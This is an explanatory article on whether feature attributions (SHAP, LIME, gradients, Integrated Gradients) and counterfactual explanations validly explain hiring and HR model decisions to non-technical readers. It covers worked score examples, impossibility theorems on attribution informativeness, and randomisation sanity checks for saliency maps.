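# Can Feature Attributions and Counterfactuals Validly Explain Model Decisions to Non-Technical Users? The Case of Hiring and HR

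## What feature attributions and counterfactuals say about a decision

Employers use software to rank job applicants, match CVs with vacancies and estimate which employees are likely to resign. Many of these tools contain a machine-learning model, which is a formula that a computer fits to past records and then applies to new people. The formula can have so many terms that even its developers cannot tell from it why a person got a particular result. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to find the reason in other ways, and two common kinds of explanation are feature attributions and counterfactuals. A feature attribution gives each item of information about a person (each "feature") a number for its share in the result, such as +35 for a degree and +25 for experience. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's record that would have led to a different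 decision, for example that the software would have recommended an interview if the applicant had three years of experience. Both are normally post-hoc explanations, meaning that they are computed after training, for a model that was not built to be readable.

Most readers of these explanations are recruiters, HR managers and line managers, and few have technical training. An explanation's validity for them depends partly on what the method computes and partly on how they interpret the result, and they may misinterpret a correctly calculated result.

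### From a record to a recommendation

A model here is a function *f* that takes one person's record *x* and returns a number *f(x)*, the score. The record is a list of features such as degree, years of experience and number of previous employers. The employer or vendor picks a cut-off, and the software recommends an interview for everyone whose score reaches it.

Explaining a model's score is a different task from explaining the recommendation based on it, a distinction central to *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a lender may extend credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, so explaining the estimated probability leaves out part of the reason for the loan. Similarly, an employer could make a retention offer to an engineer with a modest risk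 of leaving but not to a clerk with a high risk, because the engineer costs more to replace. Most attribution methods divide the score among the model's inputs, so they may not fully explain the recommendation a recruiter acts on.

### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. They add that every method for doing this relies on assumptions, because each contribution is measured relative to some reference point.

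The gradient is the oldest of them. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defines the explanation of a case as the gradient, at that case, of the model's probability for the positive class. This gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the probability rises if that feature increases very slightly and nothing else changes. Slopes describe only very small changes, so if a model awards points for reaching three years of experience and nothing beyond that, the experience slope for a candidate with five years is zero, even though her experience earned her the points. A feature like "has a degree" is either true or false, so it cannot increase slightly.

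LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around the case instead of taking the slope at a single point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. For a CV, the software would make many copies with some words randomly deleted, run the model on each copy, and give more weight to copies that resemble the original. It would then fit a linear formula to the results, using only a limited number of words. The weights in that formula are the explanation. The explanation can use words even when the model's own inputs are numerical codes that no reader could use. Ribeiro and his co-authors promise only local fidelity, meaning that the formula should track the model near this one case. They concede that if the model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

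SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Here the features are the players and the score is the proceeds. Start from a baseline, the reference case or population against which the method measures effects. Add the candidate's actual features one at a time and note how much the score moves when each one enters. The size of the move can depend on which features are already in, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and average. In symbols, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

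$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features that entered before *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the features in *S* have the candidate's own values. The bracket is the move that *i* causes on entering. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

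Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive attribution method meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the candidate's score and the base value, absent features must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not specify what "absent" means. The simplest option, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, is to take an absent feature's value from one fixed baseline case. Other options can produce very different attributions for the same candidate.

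### A worked example

Suppose a model looks at two features only, a degree and relevant experience, and the cut-off for an interview is 70.

| Candidate has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Experience only | 30 |
| Degree only | 40 |
| Both | 80 |

The candidate with both a degree and experience scores 80, and the baseline candidate with neither scores 20. The two features can be added in either order. Adding the degree first raises the score from 20 to 40, a gain of 20. Adding it after experience raises the score from 30 to 80, a gain of 50, so the degree's average gain is 35. Experience adds 10 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, an average of 25. The two averages add up to 60, the difference between the two candidates' scores.

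A recruiter who sees "degree +35, experience +25" beside a score of 80 may well ask what the candidate would have scored without the degree. Subtracting the degree's 35 points gives 45, but the model scores the same candidate at 30 when the degree is removed.

The calculation is correct. The model awards 20 points for a degree, 10 for experience, and another 30 for having both. SHAP splits the 30-point bonus equally between the two features, but removing either one removes the whole bonus. Removing the degree therefore lowers the score by 50 points, and removing experience lowers it by 40. Those effects total 90 points, but the gap to be shared out is only 60, so no pair of numbers can both add up to the gap and give the effect of each removal.

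LIME has the same problem, and its weights depend on which candidates count most in the fit. If all four possible candidates count equally, the weights are also 35 and 25. If the fit concentrates on the three candidates who differ from this one by at most one feature, the weights become 50 and 40, which match the removal effects but no longer sum to the gap.

This problem arises because the features interact. In a model that only adds up points for each feature, SHAP values equal the removal effects, and the recruiter's subtraction would be right. But someone who sees only the two numbers on a dashboard can't tell which kind of model produced them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) go further in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, arguing that Shapley values are not a natural solution to what people want from an explanation.

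The cut-off makes matters worse. Keep the same model and the same candidate, and let three employers set three different cut-offs.

| Cut-off | SHAP values for the score (degree, experience) | Without the degree (score 30) | Without experience (score 40) | Without both (score 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35, 25 | Interview | Interview | Rejection |
| 35 | 35, 25 | Rejection | Interview | Rejection |
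| 70 | 35, 25 | Rejection | Rejection | Rejection |

The attribution is identical in every row. At a cut-off of 35, the candidate's 25 points for experience make no difference to the outcome as long as she has the degree, but at 70 she cannot pass without them. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors give a starker example with three features. The feature with the largest SHAP value (10, against 6 for each of the others) has no effect on the decision, because the score is above the threshold of 1 both with it (22) and without it (2).

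One could apply SHAP to the decision itself, counting an interview as 1 and a rejection as 0. This works well at a cut-off of 35, where the degree gets 1 and experience gets 0. But both features get 0.5 at a cut-off of 25, where the candidate could lose either one and still get an interview, and also at 70, where she needs both. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors found the same ambiguity in their own examples.

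SHAP values can also hide why a candidate was rejected. Someone with a degree and no experience scores 40, below the cut-off of 70, and gets no interview. Against the "neither" baseline, his SHAP values are 20 for the degree and 0 for experience, because the baseline candidate has no experience either. Experience would have got him the interview, yet its SHAP value is zero. Against a baseline candidate with both features, that value would be −40, so whether the reader sees the gap in his CV depends on the choice of baseline.

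### Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual tests

A counterfactual explanation for that rejected candidate is that the software would have recommended an interview if the candidate had had relevant experience. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought this form of explanation into the debate on automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their standard example is a loan that a bank refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have granted at £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had had other values and all else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which gives the "closest possible world", a term they take from philosophy. Finding the nearest input with a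 different decision requires a measure of distance, and several inputs may qualify as nearest.

Fernández-Loría and his co-authors use a variant that suits a manager who asks why the system acted as it did. They reset features to a reference value, such as the average or, in this case, zero. A set of features explains the decision if resetting all of them changes it and resetting only some of them does not. For the candidate with both features, this method gives a different result at each of the three cut-offs, which the SHAP values could not. At a cut-off of 70, the degree alone and experience alone are each an explanation. At 35, the only explanation is the degree. At 25, the only explanation is the degree and experience together.

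A counterfactual test uses the same operation to check a belief about the model. Someone who believes that the degree drives this score, for example, changes the degree in the record and runs the model again. The test doesn't search for a nearest case, and if the score doesn't change, the belief was wrong. The table of cut-offs above is a set of such tests. They are easy for anyone who can run the system because, as Fernández-Loría and his co-authors point out, one can directly observe what a computer does with a different input, which is rarely possible with natural phenomena. A recruiter who sees only a finished dashboard cannot run them and must take the explanation on trust.

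The explanation and the test show only how the model behaves. Wachter et al. illustrate this with a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. He would trust her less if she had been born in another month, which shows that his belief depends on her star sign, not that star signs affect honesty. In HR, it is easy to make this mistake with resignation scores. If a model gives an employee a high risk of leaving, and the risk falls when someone lowers the overtime figure in her record, then the score depends on overtime. Finding out whether she would stay if she worked less requires evidence about employees.

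### Who reads the explanation

Non-technical users in hiring and HR do different jobs. A recruiter works through a ranked list and needs to know when to overrule it. A line manager chooses among the few remaining candidates, or receives a warning that a team member may resign and wants to know what to do about it. An HR manager is responsible for the whole procedure. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) describes HR managers as often having non-technical backgrounds, yet being responsible for decisions that must comply with anti-discrimination law, be ethically sound and make economic sense for the company. To meet that responsibility, knowing whether the same questionable reason recurs across hundreds of scores is more useful than knowing the reason for one score.

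Wachter et al. list three aims for an explanation given to someone affected by a decision, such as a job applicant: to help them understand why the decision was made, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change to get a better result in future, which is known as recourse. The last two aims are in tension, because contesting a decision treats it as a mistake, while seeking recourse means accepting the model's standard and trying to meet it.

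The same explanation will rarely serve both the decision-maker and the applicant. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors describe a rejected credit application. "Annual income is below average" may be a reasonable explanation for a manager, who wants to see what stood out. The applicant learns little from it, because reaching the average might not be enough, or might be more than she needs. They suggest comparing her application with those of similar people who obtained credit. The hiring equivalent would be to show an applicant how her record differs from those of similar applicants who got an interview, rather than from the average applicant's.

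### Five meanings of "valid"

When a vendor or a researcher calls an explanation valid, the word may refer to any of five questions:

- Is the explanation faithful, that is, does it agree with what the model actually computes?
- Does the reader understand it, in the sense of drawing correct conclusions from it?
- Does it improve the decision that the reader goes on to make?
- Does it help the person whom the decision affects?
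- Is the model's prediction itself correct?

People most often confuse an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model did, with its plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A developer could train a second program on reasons that people have written, then have it write a reason for each of the scoring model's outputs. A recruiter might read that the candidate "shows strong leadership potential", understand it and find it sensible, even though nothing ties the sentence to what the scoring model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible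 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences, such as when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with a reason for it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish its faithfulness, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". An HR team that finds fifty explanations reasonable has measured their plausibility, not their faithfulness. Because an explanation simplifies the model, somebody can always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases than to treat faithfulness as all or nothing.

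Users can misunderstand an explanation even when it is faithful to the model. The SHAP values in the worked example are faithful under their own definition, but the recruiter who subtracts 35 from 80 still gets the wrong answer. Kalff and Simbeck found something similar when they showed 410 HR managers in Germany a recruiting dashboard with and without explanations. The explanations raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard but mostly did not improve their answers to factual questions about it.

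Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked meaningful, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A faithful explanation can also fail to improve decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that an explanation can be correct, and so faithful, yet trivial. For example, every recruiter would understand the true statement "The score depends on the applicant's record", but it wouldn't help them make better decisions.

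An explanation that helps the organisation may do little for the applicant. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors mention a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack and would not have done so if he were not male. This explanation is accurate but useless to him as advice. In hiring, the equivalent would be "the software would have recommended an interview if the applicant were not a woman". An HR manager would urgently need to know this. The applicant would gain grounds for contesting the decision, but still no recourse in the sense of something she could change to get a different result.

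An explanation can also help an applicant while leading to a worse prediction. Suppose a rejected programmer learns that her score would have passed the cut-off if her CV had contained the word "Python". The explanation is faithful to the model, she understands it, and she can act on it immediately. But if she adds the word without knowing the language, the model's prediction about her becomes less accurate.

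A faithful explanation of a bad model should reveal its flaws. In a classic demonstration, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was therefore mostly right on that collection, but for reasons that would fail on any other. A hiring model can acquire the same defect from the layout of a CV template, and a good explanation should then make the recruiter trust the score less.

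## Mathematical limits on what an explanation can reveal

An explanation can expose a flaw in a model only if a sound model would have produced a different explanation. Researchers can check this without testing the explanation on people, by working out which models would produce the same explanation. If some of those models treat candidates in opposite ways, the recruiter cannot tell from the explanation which kind the employer is using.

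### Two models with the same attribution

Two hypothetical models score applicants for the same job on years of experience alone. Equal numbers of applicants have four, five and six years, and the baseline is the whole group.

| | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years | Average score | SHAP value of experience at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28 | 60 | 62 | 50 | +10 |
| Model B | 32 | 60 | 58 | 50 | +10 |

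With a single feature, the SHAP value is just the candidate's score minus the average score. For a candidate with five years of experience, a recruiter therefore sees the same screen under either model, with a score of 60 and +10 for experience. Another year would add 2 points under model A and subtract 2 under model B. If the cut-off is 61, this candidate can get an interview next year under model A, but no applicant gets one under model B.

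No way of reading the number avoids this problem. A recruiter who takes +10 to mean "more experience would help" is right about A and wrong about B. A recruiter who tosses a coin has a 50% chance of being right about each. With any rule, the chances of being right about A and about B add up to one, as they would if the recruiter had never seen the explanation.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same thing happens with every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up condition that SHAP meets, with the average score over the baseline as the base value:

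$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here *φ<sub>j</sub>* is the attribution of feature *j* and *μ* is the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference between the candidate's value and the baseline value by the model's average slope along the path from the baseline to the candidate.

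The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the candidate's value, and the baseline includes some cases further away. Second, the model comes from a rich class, meaning that whatever pattern the scores follow near the candidate, the class contains models that match it there and continue beyond it in straight-line pieces of any slope. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The proof covers features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. Neither the proof nor this extension covers yes/no features, such as whether a candidate has a degree.

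Adding a fourth group of applicants, as large as each of the others and with 20 years of experience, shows how the proof works. If model A gives them 50, the average stays at 50 and the five-year candidate's attribution stays at +10. If it gives them 90, the average rises to 60 and her attribution falls to zero. If it gives them 10, the average drops to 40 and her attribution rises to +20. The scores at four, five and six years are the same in all three cases. So however the model behaves near the candidate, adjusting the distant scores can produce any attribution. This is possible because completeness ties the attribution to an average over people who may be nothing like her.

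Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in the language of hypothesis tests. Suppose the reader must decide between "another year raises the score" and "another year lowers it" by looking only at the attributions. Specificity is the reader's worst chance of being right among models where the first statement holds, and sensitivity is the worst chance among models where the second holds. For any complete and linear method, and for any rule that the reader might use,

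$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves the same.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that more of the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which the researchers made the second inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. In the hiring example, if the model scores the three groups 40, 50 and 60, the five-year candidate's experience gets an attribution of zero because her score is average, even though each year adds 10 points.

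### Guessing on average

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined the average case. They used one-feature curves of the form *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x*, which are too simple for the main theorem to cover, and drew *a* at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve in between a quarter and a half of the models.

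They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher output. A second task was to identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but in many other cases they were also no better than guessing.

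None of the datasets came from HR. The closest was a table of credit applications, on which the networks were right about 80 per cent of the time. The experiments also tested only one use of the numbers, which was to predict the effect of a modest change to one feature. The results are a reason for caution if a recruiter wants to tell an applicant what to improve, but they matter less if the recruiter only wants to know how the applicant differs from the average.

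### Explanations that narrow down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues study whether attributions answer a given question about the model. Günther and colleagues consider counterfactuals as well, and ask the less demanding question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model that the score did not.

Günther and colleagues represent what the reader already knows as a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model could be. For example, $\mathcal{F}$ might contain every decision tree with at most three levels, where a decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a score. Once the reader sees the candidate's score, only the functions that give the candidate that score remain, and these form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Once the reader also sees the explanation, only the functions in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that would have produced that explanation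 remain, and these form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

Ruling out a few functions isn't enough. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, because the score stays flat until a record crosses one of the tree's dividing lines. A reader who learns that the gradient is zero can exclude the trees with a dividing line exactly at this candidate's record, which leaves practically every tree still possible. Günther and colleagues therefore require the remaining set to be less complex, and they measure this by Rademacher complexity:

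$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{c_1\,g(x_1)+\dots+c_n\,g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

To compute $R_n$ for a set of functions, we draw *n* records at random, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*, and give each a label, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>n</sub>*, of +1 or −1 by coin toss. We then find the function in the set whose scores best match the labels, and average the quality of that match over many draws. If a set can match every random labelling, it contains a function for every possible way of treating those people, so knowing that the model belongs to the set doesn't reveal how the model treats them. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})$ is lower than $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

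The results depend on the method and on what the reader knows about the model beforehand.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function (one that has a slope everywhere), or any polynomial | a function whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
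| Counterfactual: some case with a different decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slopes if the reader also learns the counterfactual case's score |
| Counterfactual: the nearest case with a different decision | none of these classes | any of these classes |

The gradient fails because it describes the function at only one point. A differentiable function can have the required slope at the candidate's record and turn sharply right beside it. Limiting the function's steepness does not fix this, because a slope within the limit can still reverse immediately. The rate at which the slope changes must also be limited.

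SHAP also fails on deep trees, although SHAP values draw on the whole baseline population. In the version that most software computes, a candidate's values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of records that share at least one exact feature value with her record. If every feature is a fine-grained measurement, practically no other applicant shares one. A deep enough tree can then give any finite group of other applicants any scores without changing her SHAP values.

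That argument is weaker for hiring data, where thousands of applicants share a degree or three years of experience. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative if the model gives one score to each cell of a known, finite grid and *n* is large enough. The difficulty returns when features are correlated, as age and length of career are. The SHAP calculation then includes scores for combinations that never occur, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the model can give these any score without changing any real applicant's result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a further limit on ranking correlated features.

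Günther and colleagues assume an honest provider and exact calculations, so better software would not change the negative results. They also argue that collecting more explanations would not help, because a hundred individually uninformative explanations are still uninformative when combined.

### What restores the information

A decision tree with three levels of questions has at most eight end points. A candidate's own score uses one and a counterfactual uses another, which leaves six for everyone else instead of seven. The trees consistent with both can therefore fit fewer patterns, so the counterfactual gives the reader some information about the model.

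When slopes are limited, the reader needs the score to draw conclusions about similar candidates. Suppose a counterfactual candidate scores 80 against a cut-off of 70, and the vendor guarantees that a year of experience never moves the score by more than 5 points. Any candidate who differs from her only by up to two years of experience must then also reach the cut-off. A reader who knew only that she passed could not tell whether she had any margin.

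Even if nobody can vouch for the model as a whole, the provider can still vouch for an explanation in cases close to the one being explained. A gradient becomes informative when it comes with a radius within which it changes only slowly, provided the model's slopes are limited. A guarantee can also make an anchor informative. An anchor is a rule such as "everyone with a degree and at least three years of experience gets an interview". It is informative even for trees of any depth if it holds without exception, but not if it holds in only 95 per cent of cases.

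The nearest counterfactual does well in the table because of a guarantee of this kind. Since no closer record gets a different decision, every smaller change would have failed. But practical software usually searches for a record that is close enough, without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the region around the candidate's current record. If an applicant learns that three years of experience would have been enough and reapplies with four, the model could still reject her without contradicting the explanation.

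*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers supply the missing guarantees in plain language on an explanation card. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant, and the counterfactual advises her to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The card adds that any larger amount would also work, that her housing and other loans make no difference, and that the advice holds only as long as she does not open a current account. It also warns that a new job or another dependant could change the decision. A job applicant who plans to reapply with more experience needs similar information, such as whether changing employer in the meantime would invalidate the advice.

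In its 2025 paper, the group wrote that unless the developer vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation, "current local post-hoc explanations are meaningless", and left open whether richer explanations could ever be fit for high-risk uses. In its 2026 paper, the group describes an uninformative explanation as one that gives no "robust description of the predictive behavior" of the model, and argues that extra information can often make it useful. The later wording fits the proofs better, because an uninformative counterfactual is still a true statement about the candidate's record and the altered one, even though it supports no conclusion about any other record.

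### How far the results reach in hiring

These theorems concern classes of models, while an employer uses one particular model. SHAP values that are uninformative about trees of any depth may still describe a given vendor's tree accurately, but a reader who knows nothing else about the model has no grounds for relying on them. There is also no threshold at which an informative explanation becomes a useful one. Günther and colleagues point out that relaxing the limit on how fast slopes may change widens the class from straight lines, which the score and gradient determine completely, to all differentiable functions, about which the gradient is uninformative. They cannot say where along that range explanations stop being useful in practice.

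Misleading SHAP values also occur in models that are neither contrived nor very large. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents small models in which the only feature relevant to a prediction has a SHAP value of zero, and shows that misleading values also occur in models with limited slopes. A simple hiring model can have the same kind of problem. Suppose every applicant with a degree scores 50, with or without experience, while applicants without a degree score 60 if they have experience and 20 if they don't. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 45. A candidate with both features scores 50, and her SHAP values are 0 for the degree and +5 for experience. But her experience makes no difference to her score, since everyone with a degree scores 50, and without the degree she would have scored 60.

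An explanation meant only to give the reason for one decision can still be judged by what it reveals about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues argue that all the practical methods compute their explanations by probing the model on other inputs, so an explanation either constrains the model's behavior on those inputs or fails to. Recruiters and applicants also want to know what would happen if the record were slightly different, or whether a similar candidate would fare the same, and those are questions about other inputs.

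Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, are the best case for SHAP because each SHAP value equals the feature's own contribution minus its average contribution. Yet models A and B are both additive, since each has only one feature, and their attributions were still identical. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that SHAP values are uninformative even about additive models if the separate functions can be trees of any depth. A simple remedy is to plot one curve per feature, which shows the whole additive model. Anyone who saw the curves for A and B would notice at once that one rises after five years and the other falls.

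For other models, the way out is a counterfactual test. Running the model with six years instead of five settles the question that the +10 could not. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs a search of this kind needs when nobody knows in advance where an effect might lie. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds *L*, and the question is whether the feature changes the output by at least *ε* anywhere within a distance *δ*. A test with *n* random runs never reports an effect that isn't there, and it finds a real one with probability

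$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Without the limit on the slope, the output could change and change back between two runs, however close together they were, and the runs would miss it. With a slope limit of 1, five runs have a 92 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent change in output within a 5 per cent change in one feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

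An employer with access to the model can run it that many times, but a rejected applicant usually cannot run it even once. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study a setting where an outside auditor or a group of users instead collects many decisions with their explanations and checks whether they are consistent with one another. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this requires, and Günther and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations are hard to check after the fact.

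## Randomisation tests and experiments with a known answer

A proof about a whole class of models does not show how an explanation method behaves on a particular trained model. Researchers can test this with experiments in which they already know part of the right answer. They can randomise a model so that nothing it learned from the data remains, and check whether the explanations change. Or they can build the data around a rule they chose, and check whether the explanations recover it.

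### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed scrambling as a routine check, which they call a randomisation test. They worked with neural networks that classify pictures. Such a network passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using weights, and training adjusts those weights. A saliency map is an attribution that gives each pixel of a picture a number, which software usually displays as brightness or colour. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that does not depend on them cannot show what the network has learned.

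Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers and compared the maps from before and after. In cascading randomisation, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, so each step removed more of the training. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. Their largest network, Inception v3, recognised objects in photographs, and its cascade took 17 steps. Smaller networks classified handwritten digits and items of clothing.

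A second version of the test scrambles the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained each network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the training pictures, and these networks did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared explanations for the same test pictures from a network trained on shuffled labels and one trained on the true labels. They liken the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stay the same, they do not explain the connection between scan and diagnosis.

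The paper uses several measures of similarity to decide whether a map has changed. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and the authors computed it with and without the signs of the attributions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the visual structure of two images, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

| Method | How it assigns numbers to pixels | Result |
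|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | Changed (passed) |
| GradCAM | Slopes at the last layer that still has the layout of a picture | Changed (passed) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Hardly changed (failed) |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed (failed) |
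| Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients | Slopes multiplied by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline | Visible structure stayed, signs changed |

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same on every network, no matter how many of the trained weights the researchers randomised. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

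The last row of the table is harder to judge. In the Integrated Gradients maps, a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the attributions were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when the signs were included. Pixels that had counted in favour of "bird" could now count against it, but a display that shows only the size of each attribution hides this.

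Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It needs no training and has no access to the network, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline. But the edge detector would draw that outline whatever the network did, so a map can look plausible without being faithful to the network.

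### Why the picture survives

Integrated Gradients produced this result mostly because it multiplies the gradient by the input. Even if the gradient is pure noise, multiplying it by a picture gives a noisy version of that picture, because zero pixels stay at zero and bright ones tend to get large values.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier. After randomisation, SSIM was about half as high without it. They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative sentences. Randomisation changed BERT's explanations completely, with or without the multiplier. They suggest this is because the numbers that represent a word have no visual structure to preserve, and because positive and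 negative values largely cancel when the software adds them up for each word. The image results rest on about ten pictures, and the worrying result did not carry over to text, which is what CV screening works on.

However, something like the surviving bird can occur in applicant data. Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP against a single baseline applicant give zero to any feature on which the candidate matches the baseline, whatever the model does. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes/no features, one for each skill, and the baseline is a CV with none of them. A candidate who lists five skills gets an explanation that mentions at most those five, even if a developer has replaced all the model's weights with random numbers. A recruiter who checks only that the reasons appear in the CV would approve the explanations from both the original model and the randomised one.

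### How far the verdict depends on the test

Zimmermann and Loho (2026) used the test on their own new methods in *Hidden Monotonicity*. These methods split a trained image network into two parts without negative weights, then explain those parts. One of the methods, SplitLRP, passes the output score backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs. Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of the VGG16 network and measured how similar the maps remained, where 1 means no change.

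| Method | Edge directions | Rank correlation with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
| DeepLift | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

On the first two measures, SplitLRP's output barely changes when layers are randomised, but on SSIM it changes more than that of Integrated Gradients. Using SSIM alone would therefore give quite a different ranking of the methods. Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive and attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make the numbers inside the network so large that changes to the last layers have little effect. They also conclude that their other methods depend on the weights more strongly than all the established ones. Their figures support this on SSIM, but not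 on edge directions, where those other methods score between 0.68 and 0.80.

The order of randomisation matters too. A test that starts at the output leaves the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, working, so a map that barely changes may reflect processing that the network still carries out. Zimmermann and Loho mention known shortcomings of such top-down tests and treat theirs as a complementary check. This objection does not overturn the finding against Guided Backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues obtained the same result when they randomised layers individually.

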